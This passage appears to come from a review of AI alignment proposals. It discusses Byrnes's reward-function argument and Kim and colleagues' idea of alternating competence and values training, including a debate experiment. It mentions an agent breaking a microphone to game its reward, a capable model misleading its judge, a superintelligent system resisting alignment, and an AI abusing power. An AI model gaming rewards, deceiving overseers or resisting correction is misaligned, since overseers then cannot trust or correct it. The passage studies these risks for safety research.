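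Byrnes doesn't expect an AI to start caring about people just by learning about them. Hunters and soldiers often understand very well what their targets want and fear, but attack them anyway. He also rejects the idea that rewarding cooperation will create a general habit of it, because an agent whose interests are served by cooperating in 95% of situations has no reason to cooperate in the other 5%. He thinks psychologists have made a similar mistake with psychopaths, trying to teach them to care about others but instead teaching them to fake empathy better.

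The reward is hard to write because it has to be computer code, and programmers can't simply tell the code to value people's welfare. They can make it respond to what sensors detect, but a reward that falls whenever a microphone picks up crying gives the agent a reason to break the microphone. A better reward would respond to what the agent believes about other people's feelings. But the agent forms those beliefs only as it learns, so programmers would have to find them among millions or billions of learned numbers. Byrnes locates the human reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, so it evidently evolved some connection to thoughts about others.

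Researchers can't yet test the idea on the kind of AI it is meant for, because that AI doesn't exist. Human beings are the best evidence that it could work. Kind people found companies and make discoveries, which suggests that a kind AI might be only slightly less capable. Humans are less reassuring evidence about safety, because some people with ordinary social instincts have abused power when they got it, and an AI could have far more power than any of them, as well as thousands of copies. Even a reward that accurately reproduced human kindness might therefore not be enough to make an AI safe.

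### Alternating training for competence and for values

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, propose that developers alternate between improving a model's competence (doing what people instruct it to do) and its conformity to human values (doing what it ought to do). If a developer builds a superintelligent system first and tries to align it afterwards, the system may already be able to resist. Alternating would keep competence from getting far ahead of conformity. On this proposal, goal-directed training need not leave a model's human values behind. One of Byrnes's commenters made a similar point in suggesting that developers continue character training for as long as a model learns.

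Kim and colleagues define the aim of alignment by separating a model's capacity, what it has learned, from its capability, how well it behaves. Suppose that on some agreed scale a model knows ten times as much as the best human expert but acts only three times as well. Aligning it means raising its behavior from three to ten without adding to what it knows. This definition avoids using human performance as the target, which would make no sense for a system meant to exceed it.

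Kim and colleagues' definition combines competence and conformity into one measure of how well a model behaves, so a model could close much of its gap by getting better at engineering without becoming more honest. To assess safety, a developer following the proposal would need to track competence and conformity separately.

Each round of conformity training also needs a judge of what the model ought to have done, and people may not be able to judge superhuman work. Kim and colleagues studied one suggested solution, debate, in which two models defend different answers and a judge picks one. A GPT-4o judge chose the right answer 74% of the time when GPT-4o defended it against the older GPT-4 Turbo. When the debaters swapped sides, the figure fell to 57%, so the more able model was better at misleading the judge. This supports their view that competence shouldn't get ahead of conformity. It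 also shows how a round of conformity training could go wrong if the model already argued better than its judges could judge.

They present alternation as a conceptual path, and these experiments test debate rather than alternation. Indirect evidence from other studies is mixed. After self-training, one of Shao and colleagues' models did slightly worse on HarmBench, and safety examples restored most of the loss. This resembles a round of competence training followed by a round of conformity training. But in the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues, a few conflicting examples undid most of the charter's effect. A short round of competence training with flawed rewards might likewise undo most of the values training before it. Researchers could test alternation by giving two copies of a model the same training, alternating the two kinds for one copy and leaving all the values training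 until the end for the other, and then comparing both ability and conduct.
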